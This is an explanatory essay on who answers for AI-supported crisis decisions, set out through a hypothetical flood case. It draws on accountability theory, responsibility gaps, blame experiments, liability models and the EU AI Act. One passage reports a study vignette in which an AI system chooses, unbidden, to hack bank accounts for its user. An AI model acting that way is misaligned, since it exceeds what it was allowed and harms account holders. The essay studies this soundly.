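# Who answers for AI-supported crisis decisions: dividing responsibility among developers, researchers and decision-makers

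## Roles, terms and what makes crisis decisions different

An AI-supported crisis decision is one that an official makes in a flood, an epidemic, a run of emergency calls or an armed conflict after consulting the output of a computer system. The output may be a forecast, a risk score, a ranking of districts or patients, an alert or a proposed action. The common word for all of these is *recommendation*, meaning an output that a person should consider before acting. The official holds the formal authority, but scientists, software companies and agency staff have already settled much of what a recommendation contains before the official sees it. If people drown in a district that a map showed as safe, it can be hard to work out who owes an explanation, who owes compensation and who could have prevented the deaths.

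SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025) is a broad survey of the field, written for the European Commission by a working group of Europe's science academies. The group distinguishes an emergency, which is urgent but recurs often enough for professionals to prepare, from a crisis, in which people see a severe threat to the basic values or functioning of society and must respond at once under deep uncertainty. The distinction matters because machine learning (software whose rules come from patterns in data rather than from a programmer) performs best on hazards that happen often and in similar settings. Weather forecasting and satellite image analysis are established uses of AI. Agencies also apply it to flood and drought warnings, damage assessment from drone footage, social media monitoring and emergency calls. AI agents that support decisions were still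 experimental when the group wrote.

SAPEA advises against using AI for decisions that involve moral trade-offs, for situations that depend on local knowledge nobody has recorded as data, for crises without precedent, and for building trust between people and agencies. Some of these limits may change. Its working group cites progress in predicting rare tropical cyclones, so unprecedented events could become less of a problem as models improve. But greater accuracy would not give a model the authority to decide whose farmland to flood to save a town.

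### One recommendation and the people behind it

In a hypothetical case, a screen in a regional civil protection office shows a river town in red at two in the morning, with the words "evacuation advised" and a 40% probability that the river will overtop its embankment before noon.

The work behind the red patch began years earlier with *researchers*, the scientists who create or test the underlying method or interpret its results for officials. Their choice of method can matter as much as the data. SAPEA reports a comparison of two ways of ranking the communes of Burkina Faso by social vulnerability, one based on theory and the other on statistical patterns. Both used the same datasets, yet many communes ranked most vulnerable by one method were ranked least vulnerable by the other. An official who uses such a ranking to send aid is relying on a researcher's choice of method, probably without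 knowing that the researcher made one.

A company then turned the method into a product. This company is the *developer*, the organisation that builds the system and supplies it for use. The developer chose the training data, ran the tests and set the *alert threshold*, the probability at which the output changes from "do not act" to "act". A threshold implies a judgement about costs, even though it looks like a technical setting. If an evacuation costs C and would avert a loss of L in a flood, evacuating is worthwhile on average when the probability of a flood exceeds C/L. Whoever sets a threshold of 10% is therefore treating the averted loss as ten times the cost of moving everyone out, perhaps without noticing.

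How much weight the 40% deserves depends on the system's scope conditions and calibration. *Scope conditions* are the places, hazards, data and circumstances for which someone has shown the system to work. A flood model that does well in one river basin may fail in the next, where the hydrology, sensors and historical records differ. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated system gives a 40% chance of a flood, a flood should follow about 40% of the time. A changing climate moves conditions away from those in the training data, and SAPEA warns that current models can be overconfident, especially after such a shift.

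The next role is the *integrator*, the organisation that connects the supplied model to local data, other software and working procedures. For example, when a river gauge stops reporting, the integrator's code might fill the gap with the last reading, which nobody would notice on a calm day. The integrator may also design the operator's map. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drone swarms in disaster response, argues that map scale, icons and alert settings steer an operator's attention and imply a default action before the operator has decided anything.

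The *deploying organisation* is the agency that puts the system to use. Here it is the civil protection authority, which bought the product, trained the night shift and wrote the procedure for a red alert. The *decision-maker* is the person with formal authority to order, approve or refuse the action. In this case that is a mayor, who has never seen the screen and signs the evacuation order after a phone call from the duty officer. The *accountability chain* is all these people and organisations, together with what each must answer for and to whom. One body can fill several roles, and it then carries the duties of each. A national weather service, for example, may do the research, build the model and run it.

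### Responsibility, accountability and liability

After a disaster, people use *responsibility* and *liability* almost interchangeably, and the confusion does harm. *Responsibility* is either a duty to take care of something beforehand or a share in causing what happened. *Liability* is a legal obligation to pay compensation or accept punishment, and it can exist without moral fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that writers often conflate the two, and that focusing only on who must pay leaves out much of what makes the concept of responsibility useful.

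The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens gives a much-used definition of *accountability* in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). On his definition, a person or organisation (the actor) is accountable to an audience (the forum) if the actor has to explain and defend its conduct there, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and consequences may follow for the actor. Bovens preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because some forums, such as ombudsmen, often have no power to punish but still obtain redress.

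In the flood case, one of the three can easily apply without another. The mayor may have to account to the town council for an order that was sensible. An engineer at the developer may share responsibility for a bad threshold but face no legal claim. The developer may owe compensation under a rule that applies even if nobody was careless.

The definition also excludes transparency and control, which can be mistaken for accountability. A developer that publishes its test results is transparent, which helps a forum do its work, but no one in particular can demand an answer from it. A ministry that orders agencies to use a certain system exercises control, which doesn't necessarily require anyone to explain anything. Accountability in this sense mostly comes after the event, though people who expect to be questioned tend to behave differently beforehand.

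According to Bovens, public bodies face at least five kinds of forum: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. The same person can satisfy one forum and fail another. After the flood, the council might ask whether the mayor showed good judgement, a court whether the order was lawful, an auditor whether the software was worth its price, fellow hydrologists whether the method was sound, and a residents' association why the buses came late.

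Bovens was writing about European public institutions, and his scheme fits private developers less well. Voters cannot remove a private developer, and it may have to explain itself only to the customer who signed the contract. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, adapt the scheme to machine learning by treating it as four questions: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The accountable party need not be the one that caused the harm. For example, an agency that bought the system may have to answer for the harm because it has the money, the rank or the ability to explain.

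### Many hands and responsibility gaps

Identifying who is responsible is difficult for a reason that predates AI. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*: so many officials contribute to what a government does that outsiders struggle to establish who contributed what, and how much each should answer for. Bovens adds the effect of time. Committee members inherit practices they did not choose, add a few of their own and leave before the results arrive, so an organisation's conduct emerges from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The alert threshold for a river could easily become an orphaned decision. The engineer who set it may have changed jobs and the official who accepted it may have retired, while the night shift treats it as a fact about the river and not as a choice someone made.

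The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996 and added three other barriers to accountability alongside many hands. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, explain how each one hides blame. Talk of "bugs" presents software errors as unavoidable, so nobody asks whether an error came from faulty work. Blaming the computer substitutes a machine for a person who could answer for the harm. Ownership without liability lets a company keep its rights in a product while disclaiming responsibility for harm in its terms of service. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac 25* applies the same four barriers to the accidents with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s, so none of them depends on machine learning. Machine learning does add new excuses, since people can now say "every model has an error rate" where they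 used to say "all software has bugs".

A harder problem is the *responsibility gap*, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 in writing about machines that learn. It arises when harm has occurred but nobody meets the usual conditions for being held responsible. In Longo's description of an organisation, everyone involved has an excuse, and each excuse may be true. The designers say they built only an early framework, the data scientists that they picked the best metric, the testers that they confirmed the system met its requirements, management that it relied on expert advice, and the operator that the system acted on its own.

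Longo's list of excuses could equally illustrate the problem of many hands, which needs a different remedy from a responsibility gap. When many hands are involved, someone may well be at fault, and good records would help an investigator find that person. If there is a true responsibility gap, an investigator with perfect records could still find that everyone acted reasonably. Where an official still approves each action, as in the flood case, the problem seems more likely to be many hands, and a claim that "nobody is responsible" deserves suspicion until someone has checked the records.

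Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are four responsibility gaps rather than one. Longo summarises them, and an invented example can illustrate each.

- The *culpability gap* opens when no human can fairly take the blame. During an epidemic a hospital ranks patients with a model that its developer tested properly. A new variant of the virus changes the symptoms overnight, and patients die before anyone could have known.
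- A *moral accountability gap* exists when the people involved cannot explain to others why a decision came out as it did. A rescue coordinator sends a drone swarm to the north bank because the map gave it a higher score. Asked by a survivor from the south bank for the reason, the coordinator can only repeat the score.
- In a *public accountability gap*, citizens get no explanation from public institutions. Residents ask why their street received no flood alert, and the authority cannot tell them because its supplier treats the model as a trade secret.
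- The *active responsibility gap* comes before any harm: nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent it. A dispatch centre changes its telephone system. The developer waits for complaints, the centre trusts the original tests, and no one checks whether the software still ranks calls correctly.

The culpability gap may sometimes be the right result, since people can suffer harm for which no one deserves blame, and the law can still provide compensation. The other three gaps are organisational failures that can be addressed, for example by requiring explanations in a contract and giving a named person the job of checking.

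Adding a human supervisor is the usual response, but this alone closes none of the gaps. Following work by Sterz and colleagues, Longo says that effective oversight requires the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. A supervisor who lacks these risks becoming what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest the system who takes the blame for failures they could barely control.

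### What a crisis changes

In ordinary planning, decisions with wider effects are given more time. A city may debate a new embankment for years. In a crisis, equally far-reaching decisions must be made quickly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments quickly ordered lockdowns and travel bans whose effects they poorly understood. Choosing to wait for better information also harmed people.

Many crisis decisions are also irreversible. Designers of human-centred software prefer to let users act in small, reversible steps, but no one can undo a missile strike or the release of floodwater onto a village. Even when correction is possible, it is slow, because people under pressure tend to stick with their first judgement and interpret new information as supporting it.

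Roles also shift during a crisis. Volunteers arrive, the army takes over transport, and an analyst who was reading satellite images at noon may be coordinating boats by evening. An accountability chain that an agency drew up beforehand may not match the people who acted. There may be no single decision-maker, only many people improvising with partial information. People's preferences can change too. There is experimental evidence that time pressure makes people favour equal shares over the most efficient allocation, but the objective that a developer wrote into the software months earlier stays the same.

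All this weakens the usual grounds for blaming the person who gives the order. The mayor had twenty minutes to decide, while the developer had months to think about the threshold, which is a strong reason to consider the developer's responsibility. But that argument has limits, because only people on the spot can see that the bridge is already closed or that the gauge has sent no readings since midnight, and a developer cannot foresee every such fact.

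### Four stages of automation

How much responsibility shifts from decision-makers to developers and researchers also depends on which part of the work the software does. Automation researchers divide decision-making into four stages, and an agency can automate each to a different degree.

| Stage | What the software does in the flood case | What is left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collects gauge readings, satellite images and residents' posts | Asking what is missing: an image shows the extent of the water, not who lacks drinking water |
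| Analysis | Produces the probability and the map | Judging whether the forecast fits this river on this night |
| Choice | Selects "evacuate", or ranks the districts | Approving, changing or refusing |
| Execution | Sends the alert to every phone | Stopping or correcting it, if there is time |

Some systems cover all four stages because people are too slow. An earthquake warning, for example, has only seconds to arrive before the shaking. Forecast-based financing, which releases aid money when a forecast crosses a set level, does so for a different reason. Its supporters want a transparent rule to replace political discretion, although whoever sets the level then has that discretion.

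For the last two stages, SAPEA uses three common labels. With a human *in the loop*, nothing happens until a person approves it. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts within set limits while a person watches and can intervene. With a human *out of the loop*, it runs without routine oversight. These labels describe formal authority, which can overstate how much control a person actually has. A mayor who must approve every evacuation is in the loop, but if she cannot question the analysis, her approval adds little. SAPEA also points out that the classic models of automation assume one operator in a stable setting, which is rare in a crisis.

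An official can trust a system's recommendation too much or too little. *Over-trust* is relying on a system where it is wrong or outside its tested range. *Under-trust* is disregarding a system when following it would have led to a better decision. *Automation bias*, which experimenters have studied in many settings, is the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for evidence. A mayor who evacuates because of a stale gauge reading and a mayor who ignores a sound warning after two false alarms may have had the same screen and training. More human control would help in the first case but could do harm in the second. SAPEA found no evidence yet on how much control suits which kind of crisis work.

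## Accountability models: who answers first, and to whom

Suppose that in the flood case the mayor evacuates the streets the map shows in red, but an outdated gauge reading has left a low-lying district unmarked, and four people drown there. By morning their relatives want to know who will answer for the deaths. A proper investigation may take a year, so someone has to come forward before anybody knows what went wrong.

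An *accountability model* is a rule that names in advance the person or organisation that must explain first and, in some versions, pay first. An investigator can still find later that someone else was at fault. The five main candidates are the decision-maker, the deploying organisation, the developer, everyone involved (in proportion to their part), and a fund that pays victims regardless of fault.

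### The decision-maker answers alone

Many fire services and disaster agencies use incident command, in which one named commander directs the response and answers for it. An aircraft's captain similarly has final authority over the flight. This arrangement makes clear whose orders count during an emergency and whom to question afterwards, without the need to consult a software contract. A commander who expects to answer personally also has a reason to ask hard questions before acting.

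Oleksandr Balanutsa, Ukraine's ambassador to the United Arab Emirates and a former deputy defence minister, defended this model at a panel discussion in May 2026. He said that if a system recommends a wrong decision, "the responsibility lies with the person who presses the button" (Khaleej Times, *'People make the call'*, 2026). Drawing on Ukraine's experience of war, he worried that people would pass accountability to a machine when lives were at stake. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* disagreed about whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for a flawed recommendation. One of them, a doctor in psychiatry, expected the doctor to be at fault in the end, because overseeing the system is the doctor's job.

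But the person who presses the button may decide very little. At the same panel, the director of the UAE's National Operations Center said that response teams often had 90 seconds to act on missile and drone threats. Nobody can check in 90 seconds how a system has combined its sensor data. Balanutsa himself warned that with the wrong metrics, everything can look fine on the screen while the user heads in the wrong direction. An operator who sees nothing amiss on the screen can hardly know that the metrics are wrong. In that case, whoever chose the metrics made the serious mistake, but the button rule would not hold that person responsible.

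Elish's term *moral crumple zone* describes this outcome. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex system, a human operator can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Longo adds that oversight rules can make this worse when they appear to the operator as a prompt to confirm. The operator keeps formal responsibility but may lose any practical chance to interrupt or disagree.

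In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026), management professor Michael Santoro describes a related mistake, which he calls the "oversight fallacy". He argues that governments attach accountability to the visible final result, although people earlier in the process have already settled the objectives, data and trade-offs. Many troubling results come from systems that work as their designers intended, so a reviewer who looks for malfunctions will miss them.

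Putting all the responsibility on one person also probably doesn't make that person more careful. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, asked 96 hospital physicians to diagnose ten written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Physicians who had read that they bore full responsibility got 59.6% of the final diagnoses right, compared with 59.2% in a group that read no such statement. Each group had only 24 people, so the true effect could be as large as nine points in either direction. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that personal responsibility alone prevents errors.

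### How people divide blame between humans and machines

Elish's idea is partly a claim about how people behave, and several experiments published in 2026 provide evidence about it. Their results differ, mostly because the machine was more autonomous in some scenarios than in others.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors. Each read about two of four accidents involving generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript or the deletion of a company's files, and divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the checks, 69 (36%) had put some fault on the AI in at least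 one case.

The researchers wanted to know where that fault would go. One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The same participant's second answer was 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user. The company's share fell by 10 percentage points, though it would have risen to 55% if the company had taken over the AI's share. Nguyen and colleagues call such a shift "blame leakage". By their broadest measure, it occurred in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%).

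That figure probably overstates the problem. Scaling up the three remaining shares until they total 100% raises the victim's and the user's shares, even if the person judges neither more harshly. After allowing for this, the researchers found leakage in 26 of 95 answers (27%). Even at this lower rate, blaming the machine can hurt victims, because in American law a larger share of fault usually means less compensation and sometimes none.

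People who overrule an AI system may also be judged more harshly. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, analysed answers from 2,808 people, most of them American and German laypeople, along with 248 German physicians. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on the dose of chemotherapy, then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale. American participants rated a nonstandard dose 5.16 on average if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if the AI had advised the standard dose. They rated the standard dose 5.45 with the AI's support and 5.03 against its advice. The AI's support therefore raised the American rating of the same treatment by about 0.4 points, although the effect was less consistent in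 the German samples.

This is a problem for the button rule. If officials answer alone, and a forum will find them more reasonable when they followed the software, then following it is safest for their careers, even when they suspect it is wrong. The effect is small, and the evidence comes from medicine, where there is an accepted standard of care. No such standard exists for an unprecedented flood, so the software's advice might count for more there.

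*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct support for Elish. In four studies, about 1,800 participants in total read about a bank employee working with either an AI system or another human. The team made a mistake, such as rejecting loan applicants unfairly, but the description did not reveal which member had caused it. Participants assigned the employee 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the partner was an AI. They did this even when they had to imagine being the employee, although people usually prefer to shift blame away from themselves. The researchers attribute the effect to people seeing an AI as tied to its instructions and a human colleague as free to object. They did not register their plans in advance, which leaves more room for chance findings, but the effect appeared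 in all four studies.

People can blame an AI more than its user when they see that the AI chose the harmful act. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked participants about an AI system that hacked bank accounts to make money for its user. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, they rated the AI's blame at 74 and the user's at 50. In another version that included the developer, participants saw the user as less of a cause of the harm, but their view of the AI did not change. An inquiry that considers only the operator and the machine may therefore judge the operator more harshly than one that also considers the developer.

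Operators' sense of responsibility depends on having a choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone in ten emergencies. The screen listed six possible actions, but for some participants a support system had greyed out all but four, two or one. Everyone could also reject all the actions, but people did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. The last flight always ended in a crash. People with a single selectable action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The groups did not differ in how responsible they held the developer, even though those with a single action felt less responsible themselves.

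A mayor who approves an evacuation is somewhere between these cases. She set the goal and agreed to the means the software proposed, which most resembles the bank team, where people leaned towards blaming the human. But none of the participants was judging a real disaster. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, each participant judged one invented legal decision with a bad outcome, and the results may not carry over to legal professionals. Much of this research shares these limits. A real inquiry would hear months of evidence. The crumple zone is therefore a plausible danger, most of all in the first days, when the mayor is the only person involved whose name the public knows.

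A defender of command responsibility can accept all this and still want the commander to speak first. The commander can explain what she saw, what she knew and why she acted without accepting blame for the map. The people who supplied the map then answer questions about it. This argument works if the commander had a real opportunity to refuse and someone will go on to question the suppliers. It fails on both counts for an operator who had 90 seconds and one sensible-looking option, unless the organisation above the operator answers as well.

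### The deploying organisation answers for everything it uses

Under this model, the civil protection authority answers for the map as if its own staff had drawn it. It cannot excuse itself to the relatives by blaming the supplier. The model closely resembles *vicarious liability* in employment law, which makes an employer pay for harm that an employee causes at work, even if the employer knew nothing about it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that applying the same rule to AI would stop a company from escaping liability by replacing a worker with software and then blaming the software's "autonomy".

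The agency also made many of the decisions that mattered, including buying the system, writing the procedure for a red alert and deciding how many people would work the night shift. Santoro wants governments to answer for such decisions because they give a system part of their own authority when they authorise it. An organisation can also outlast its staff. The official who accepted the alert threshold may have retired, but the agency still has an address, a budget and, ideally, records.

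Critics can object that this makes the agency answer for things it could not have known. A small town may have no one who can evaluate a flood model, and the supplier may refuse to show how the model works. If the town then pays for damage caused by a hidden fault, the money comes from taxpayers and the developer has less reason to fix the fault. The agency's managers can also accept responsibility in public and then discipline the duty officer in private, which makes the officer a crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little control over.

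Contract law deals fairly well with the first part of this objection. An agency that knows it will have to answer can demand test results, access to records and a promise of repayment before it buys, and can refuse the product if the supplier will not agree. Two organisations with lawyers are much better placed to divide the costs than a bereaved family is. But this assumes the agency has some bargaining power. A ministry might, but a town of 8,000 people that depends on a large software company probably does not, unless many towns buy together or the law sets minimum terms for them.

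### The developer answers for defects

A developer knows things about its system that customers cannot easily discover, and it can correct a fault for all of them at once. If the flood model underestimates fast-rising rivers, a repair by the developer will protect every town that uses it, not just the one that noticed the problem. Another argument, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, comes from Justice Roger Traynor of the Supreme Court of California. He reasoned in 1944 that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost across the public, while an injured person has to bear it alone. Product liability, which can require a manufacturer to pay for a defect without proof of carelessness, partly follows this reasoning.

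The main difficulty is defining a defect. If people drown in a flood that a well-calibrated forecast gave a 10% chance of happening, the forecast may still have been as good as anyone could make it. In the stale gauge case, the developer's model may have worked correctly on bad data from the integrator's code.

Although one missed forecast proves little, a pattern of misses can show that a system is defective. Suppose a system has issued 100 independent forecasts of a 40% chance of flooding. About 40 floods should follow, and chance alone will rarely push the number below 30 or above 50. If 70 floods follow, the stated probabilities were wrong, and the developer owes an explanation. But one town may receive only five such forecasts in a decade. Even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, four or five floods would follow about 9% of the time, instead of the expected two. Evidence of a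 defect therefore has to be pooled from many places, and usually only the developer has it. An accountability model that makes developers answer for defects will work poorly unless someone can compel them to hand over that evidence.

Many experts want developers to bear much of the responsibility for AI risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination and false information to cyberattacks and weapons. For each risk in their own field, they rated seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of an actor's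 obligation to lead efforts against the risk, its capability to do so and its causal influence on the harm.

Developers of general-purpose AI received median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 to 3. The position of users is less clear. The paper's results describe them as having at most moderate responsibility, but it later includes them among actors with moderate to high responsibility across many risks.

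The relatives in the flooded district cannot use these ratings to decide whom to blame. The experts considered who should deal with a type of risk in the future, but the relatives want to know who contributed to four deaths. An actor can be fully able to reduce a risk and still have played no part in a particular accident. The highest ratings also went to companies that build general-purpose models. A specialised firm or a weather service would probably have built the flood model, and the study rated specialised developers separately. Because each expert gave one combined rating, readers cannot tell whether a 5 meant that developers cause the harm, that they have the skills to prevent it or that they have a duty to try.

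The results also depend on the choice of experts. They were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues say that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values and that more data will not settle them. They also say their results cannot show how best to hold each actor accountable. The study does support an expectation that developers and governments will act before a disaster. If a developer did nothing about a known weakness, that expectation becomes part of the case against it, but someone still has to establish the facts.

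### Everyone answers for their own part

Under a fourth approach, each participant bears a share of responsibility based on what they controlled, knew and could have prevented. In the flood case, the integrator wrote the code that filled the gap with an old reading, and it could easily have added a warning. The authority could have asked for such a warning when it tested the system. The developer could have made the model reject a gauge that reports exactly the same level for hours during a storm. The mayor could see none of this, so her share is small, but it would grow if it turned out that she knew at midnight that the gauge was dead.

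This is the fairest of the models, because blame follows what each person could have done. It also resembles the way people judge harm. Nguyen and colleagues tested a psychological theory in which blame for an unintended harm depends on whether a person caused it, had an obligation to prevent it and had the capacity to do so. They compared pairs of parties in the same accident. When a mock juror thought one party met more of these conditions than the other, the juror assigned that party at least as much fault in 84% of pairs. When a juror thought both parties met the same conditions, their shares were within ten percentage points of each other in only 37% of pairs. This suggests that people rank the parties fairly consistently, but that their exact percentages are much less reliable.

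Victims may find this model the hardest to use because they have to identify every party involved, obtain records from each and wait while lawyers argue over each party's share of liability. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which many actors share a responsibility and none of them carries it. Sharing responsibility may also make people less attentive before any harm occurs. In Liu and Wu's experiment, physicians who had read that they and the AI's developers were equally responsible got 49.6% of their diagnoses right, compared with 59.2% for physicians who read no such statement. The experiment had so few participants that this difference could be due to chance, but the first group's confidence also matched their accuracy much less well, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

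The same experiment suggests a remedy. Another group of physicians received reminders of their responsibility whenever they disagreed with the AI, and they got 71.7% right. The study was small and conducted online, and the reminders might lose their effect after a few hundred alerts. Even so, it seems better to tell people what they are responsible for checking when they can check it than to announce that everyone shares responsibility.

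An old legal rule for compensation is *joint and several liability*. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a victim who loses $100,000 and is 1% at fault. One defendant is 98% at fault but has little money, and a richer defendant is 1% at fault. Under the rule, the victim may collect the full $99,000 from the richer defendant, who must then try to recover the other defendant's share. This spares the victim a long wait but is hard on a defendant who did almost nothing wrong. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest a narrow version that would apply only to those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care.

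### A fund pays, and others explain

Unlike all the models so far, a *no-fault fund* compensates people without first finding somebody who must answer. New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries without proof of fault since the 1970s, and in exchange it bars most lawsuits for the same injuries. A crisis fund could pay the four families within weeks, while a separate inquiry finds out what happened to the gauge.

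The case for such a fund is strongest when no one did anything wrong, as at the hospital whose ranking model failed on a new virus variant. Its patients need help whether or not an expert can find a defect. A fund would also protect victims from the blame that Nguyen and colleagues observed shifting onto them. If compensation does not depend on fault, a juror's belief that the family should have left the house sooner would not affect what the family receives.

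Critics fear that a payment from a fund will end the matter. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, but they can force a company to produce its records, and the risk of being sued gives it a reason to be careful. If a fund pays every time, an agency might keep using a poor system because somebody else meets the cost. Families could receive a cheque and a letter of regret without learning why their relatives died.

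That is why the duty to explain has to stand on its own. An inquiry would need the power to call witnesses and demand records from both officials and private suppliers. The fund could keep some pressure on the organisations involved by charging higher contributions to those with a bad record, or by recovering its money from anyone the inquiry finds seriously at fault. These measures would bring back some of the disputes the fund was meant to avoid, but the families would no longer have to wait for the outcome.

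A fund for AI-supported decisions would also have to decide whom to cover. In a flood, a wrong map may cause some deaths but not others. It would be strange to compensate some bereaved families and turn away their neighbours, and working out which deaths the map caused would require the slow investigation that the fund exists to avoid. The simplest solution is to cover all deaths and injuries from the disaster, whether or not software played a part, but this would cost far more and make the fund a general disaster scheme.

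### Which forum suits which question

An accountability model has to settle who receives the answer as well as who answers first, because a good answer to the wrong audience can leave the important question unanswered. The kinds of forum Bovens describes differ in what they can find out, how quickly they act and what they can do about their findings.

A superior can act the same night. The head of the authority can switch off the map, replace an exhausted duty officer and ask whether the staff followed the procedure, without proving anything to a legal standard. But the head may also have approved the purchase, so someone else should make the final judgment on it.

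Courts are much slower, but a judge, unlike a relative or journalist, can order a supplier to produce documents and an agency to pay. However, the proceedings are limited to legal questions between particular parties, so a court might decide that the mayor acted lawfully without ever considering whether a 10% threshold was a sensible policy for the town.

That question is for a council or parliament. Santoro separates administrative errors, such as poor calibration, data selection or monitoring, from political ones, which are failures to define and authorise a trade-off between values. The stale gauge was an administrative error, which an auditor or technical inquiry can deal with. The alert threshold is a political choice, so elected representatives should defend or change it. Santoro observes that residents usually complain to politicians once the harm is visible, long after the decisive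 choices were made. A useful parliamentary hearing would therefore call the people who authorised the system as well as those who used it that night.

Professional bodies can judge whether a competent hydrologist or doctor would have acted the same way, which judges and politicians often cannot do. In licensed professions, they can also bar a person from practising. Much software work requires no licence, so the engineer who wrote the gauge code may have no professional forum to answer to. Independent engineers could still review the code, but they would only advise another forum and could not impose sanctions.

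The affected people know things that the other forums may miss, such as when an alert arrives in a language that half the street does not read. They are also the best judges of whether an explanation makes sense to people living with the decision. They can rarely force anyone to attend on their own, so they need to be included in proceedings run by others, with the right to ask questions. Their position is weakest in armed conflict, where they may live in a different country from the decision-makers, with no vote there and little access to its courts.

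### Comparing the five models

For most civil emergencies, the deploying organisation seems the best choice to answer first. The public can find it, it can pay, and it had time to prepare. The decision-maker should then explain the decision she made with the information she had, and the developer and integrator should answer to the agency and the courts for their own work. A fund becomes more attractive when there are many victims or nobody appears to be at fault. The ratings in the table are judgements, and the evidence on prevention is especially thin because Liu and Wu's small medical experiment is the only direct test among the studies above.

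| Who answers first | Prevention | Fairness | Speed of redress | Risk that nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker alone | May encourage care at the last moment; leaves design faults in place | Poor if the person could not check or refuse the recommendation | Quick explanation; little money for victims | Low at first, but questions may stop before they reach the supplier |
| Deploying organisation | Good for purchasing, training and procedures; weaker for hidden faults | Good for victims; hard on small agencies that cannot inspect what they buy | Fairly quick, with one known address and a budget | Low, unless supplier secrecy or legal immunity gets in the way |
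| Developer, for defects | Good for faults that many customers share | Good for proven defects; poor if the error was local | Slow, because victims need technical evidence | High if the error was within the system's stated limits |
| Everyone, by their part | Good if each party knows its own duty; equal shares may reduce care | Best match between blame and control | Slow, unless victims can claim everything from one party | High if the shares are vague |
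| No-fault fund with a separate inquiry | Weak, unless contributions rise with a bad record | Good for victims; says little about wrongdoing | Fastest | Low for payment; high for explanation if the inquiry lacks powers |

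## Duties that the law already assigns

The law already assigns some duties to particular organisations, which limits an agency's choice of accountability model. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers and the agencies that use their systems to take precautions. Product liability law lets injured people claim compensation, and data protection law restricts some automated decisions about individuals. American federal law, by contrast, often shields an agency and its supplier from lawsuits.

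### Which crisis tools are high-risk

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and its *Annex III* lists the uses that qualify. Point 5(d) covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, set priorities among dispatches, or triage emergency patients.

Other entries cover parts of crisis work. One covers software that helps authorities decide whether a person is eligible for essential public assistance, which could include relief payments after a flood. Another covers software that assesses the health risk posed by someone entering a member state, which border officials might use in an epidemic. The list also includes safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

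Annex III has no entry for forecasting a flood, a storm or an epidemic, or for warning the public about one. The map in the river town is therefore probably not high-risk, although an error in it could kill more people than one misranked emergency call. Even if the map counts as a safety component because its purpose is to protect people, the entry on infrastructure covers only the sectors it names, and river embankments are not among them.

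The same forecast can become part of a high-risk system when someone uses it for something else. If the rescue service feeds the map into software that decides which streets get boats first, that software falls under point 5(d) because it sets dispatch priorities.

AKOS's *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, explains that even a listed system can avoid the high-risk label. It must pose no significant risk of harm, for example because it barely affects the outcome of a decision, and meet one of the conditions in Article 6(3). Software that only transcribes emergency calls might qualify, but software that ranks them probably would not, because the ranking determines who waits when there are too few ambulances. The developer makes this assessment itself, though it must document its reasons and regulators can ask to see them. A developer has an interest in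 calling a ranking "advice", even if dispatchers almost always follow it.

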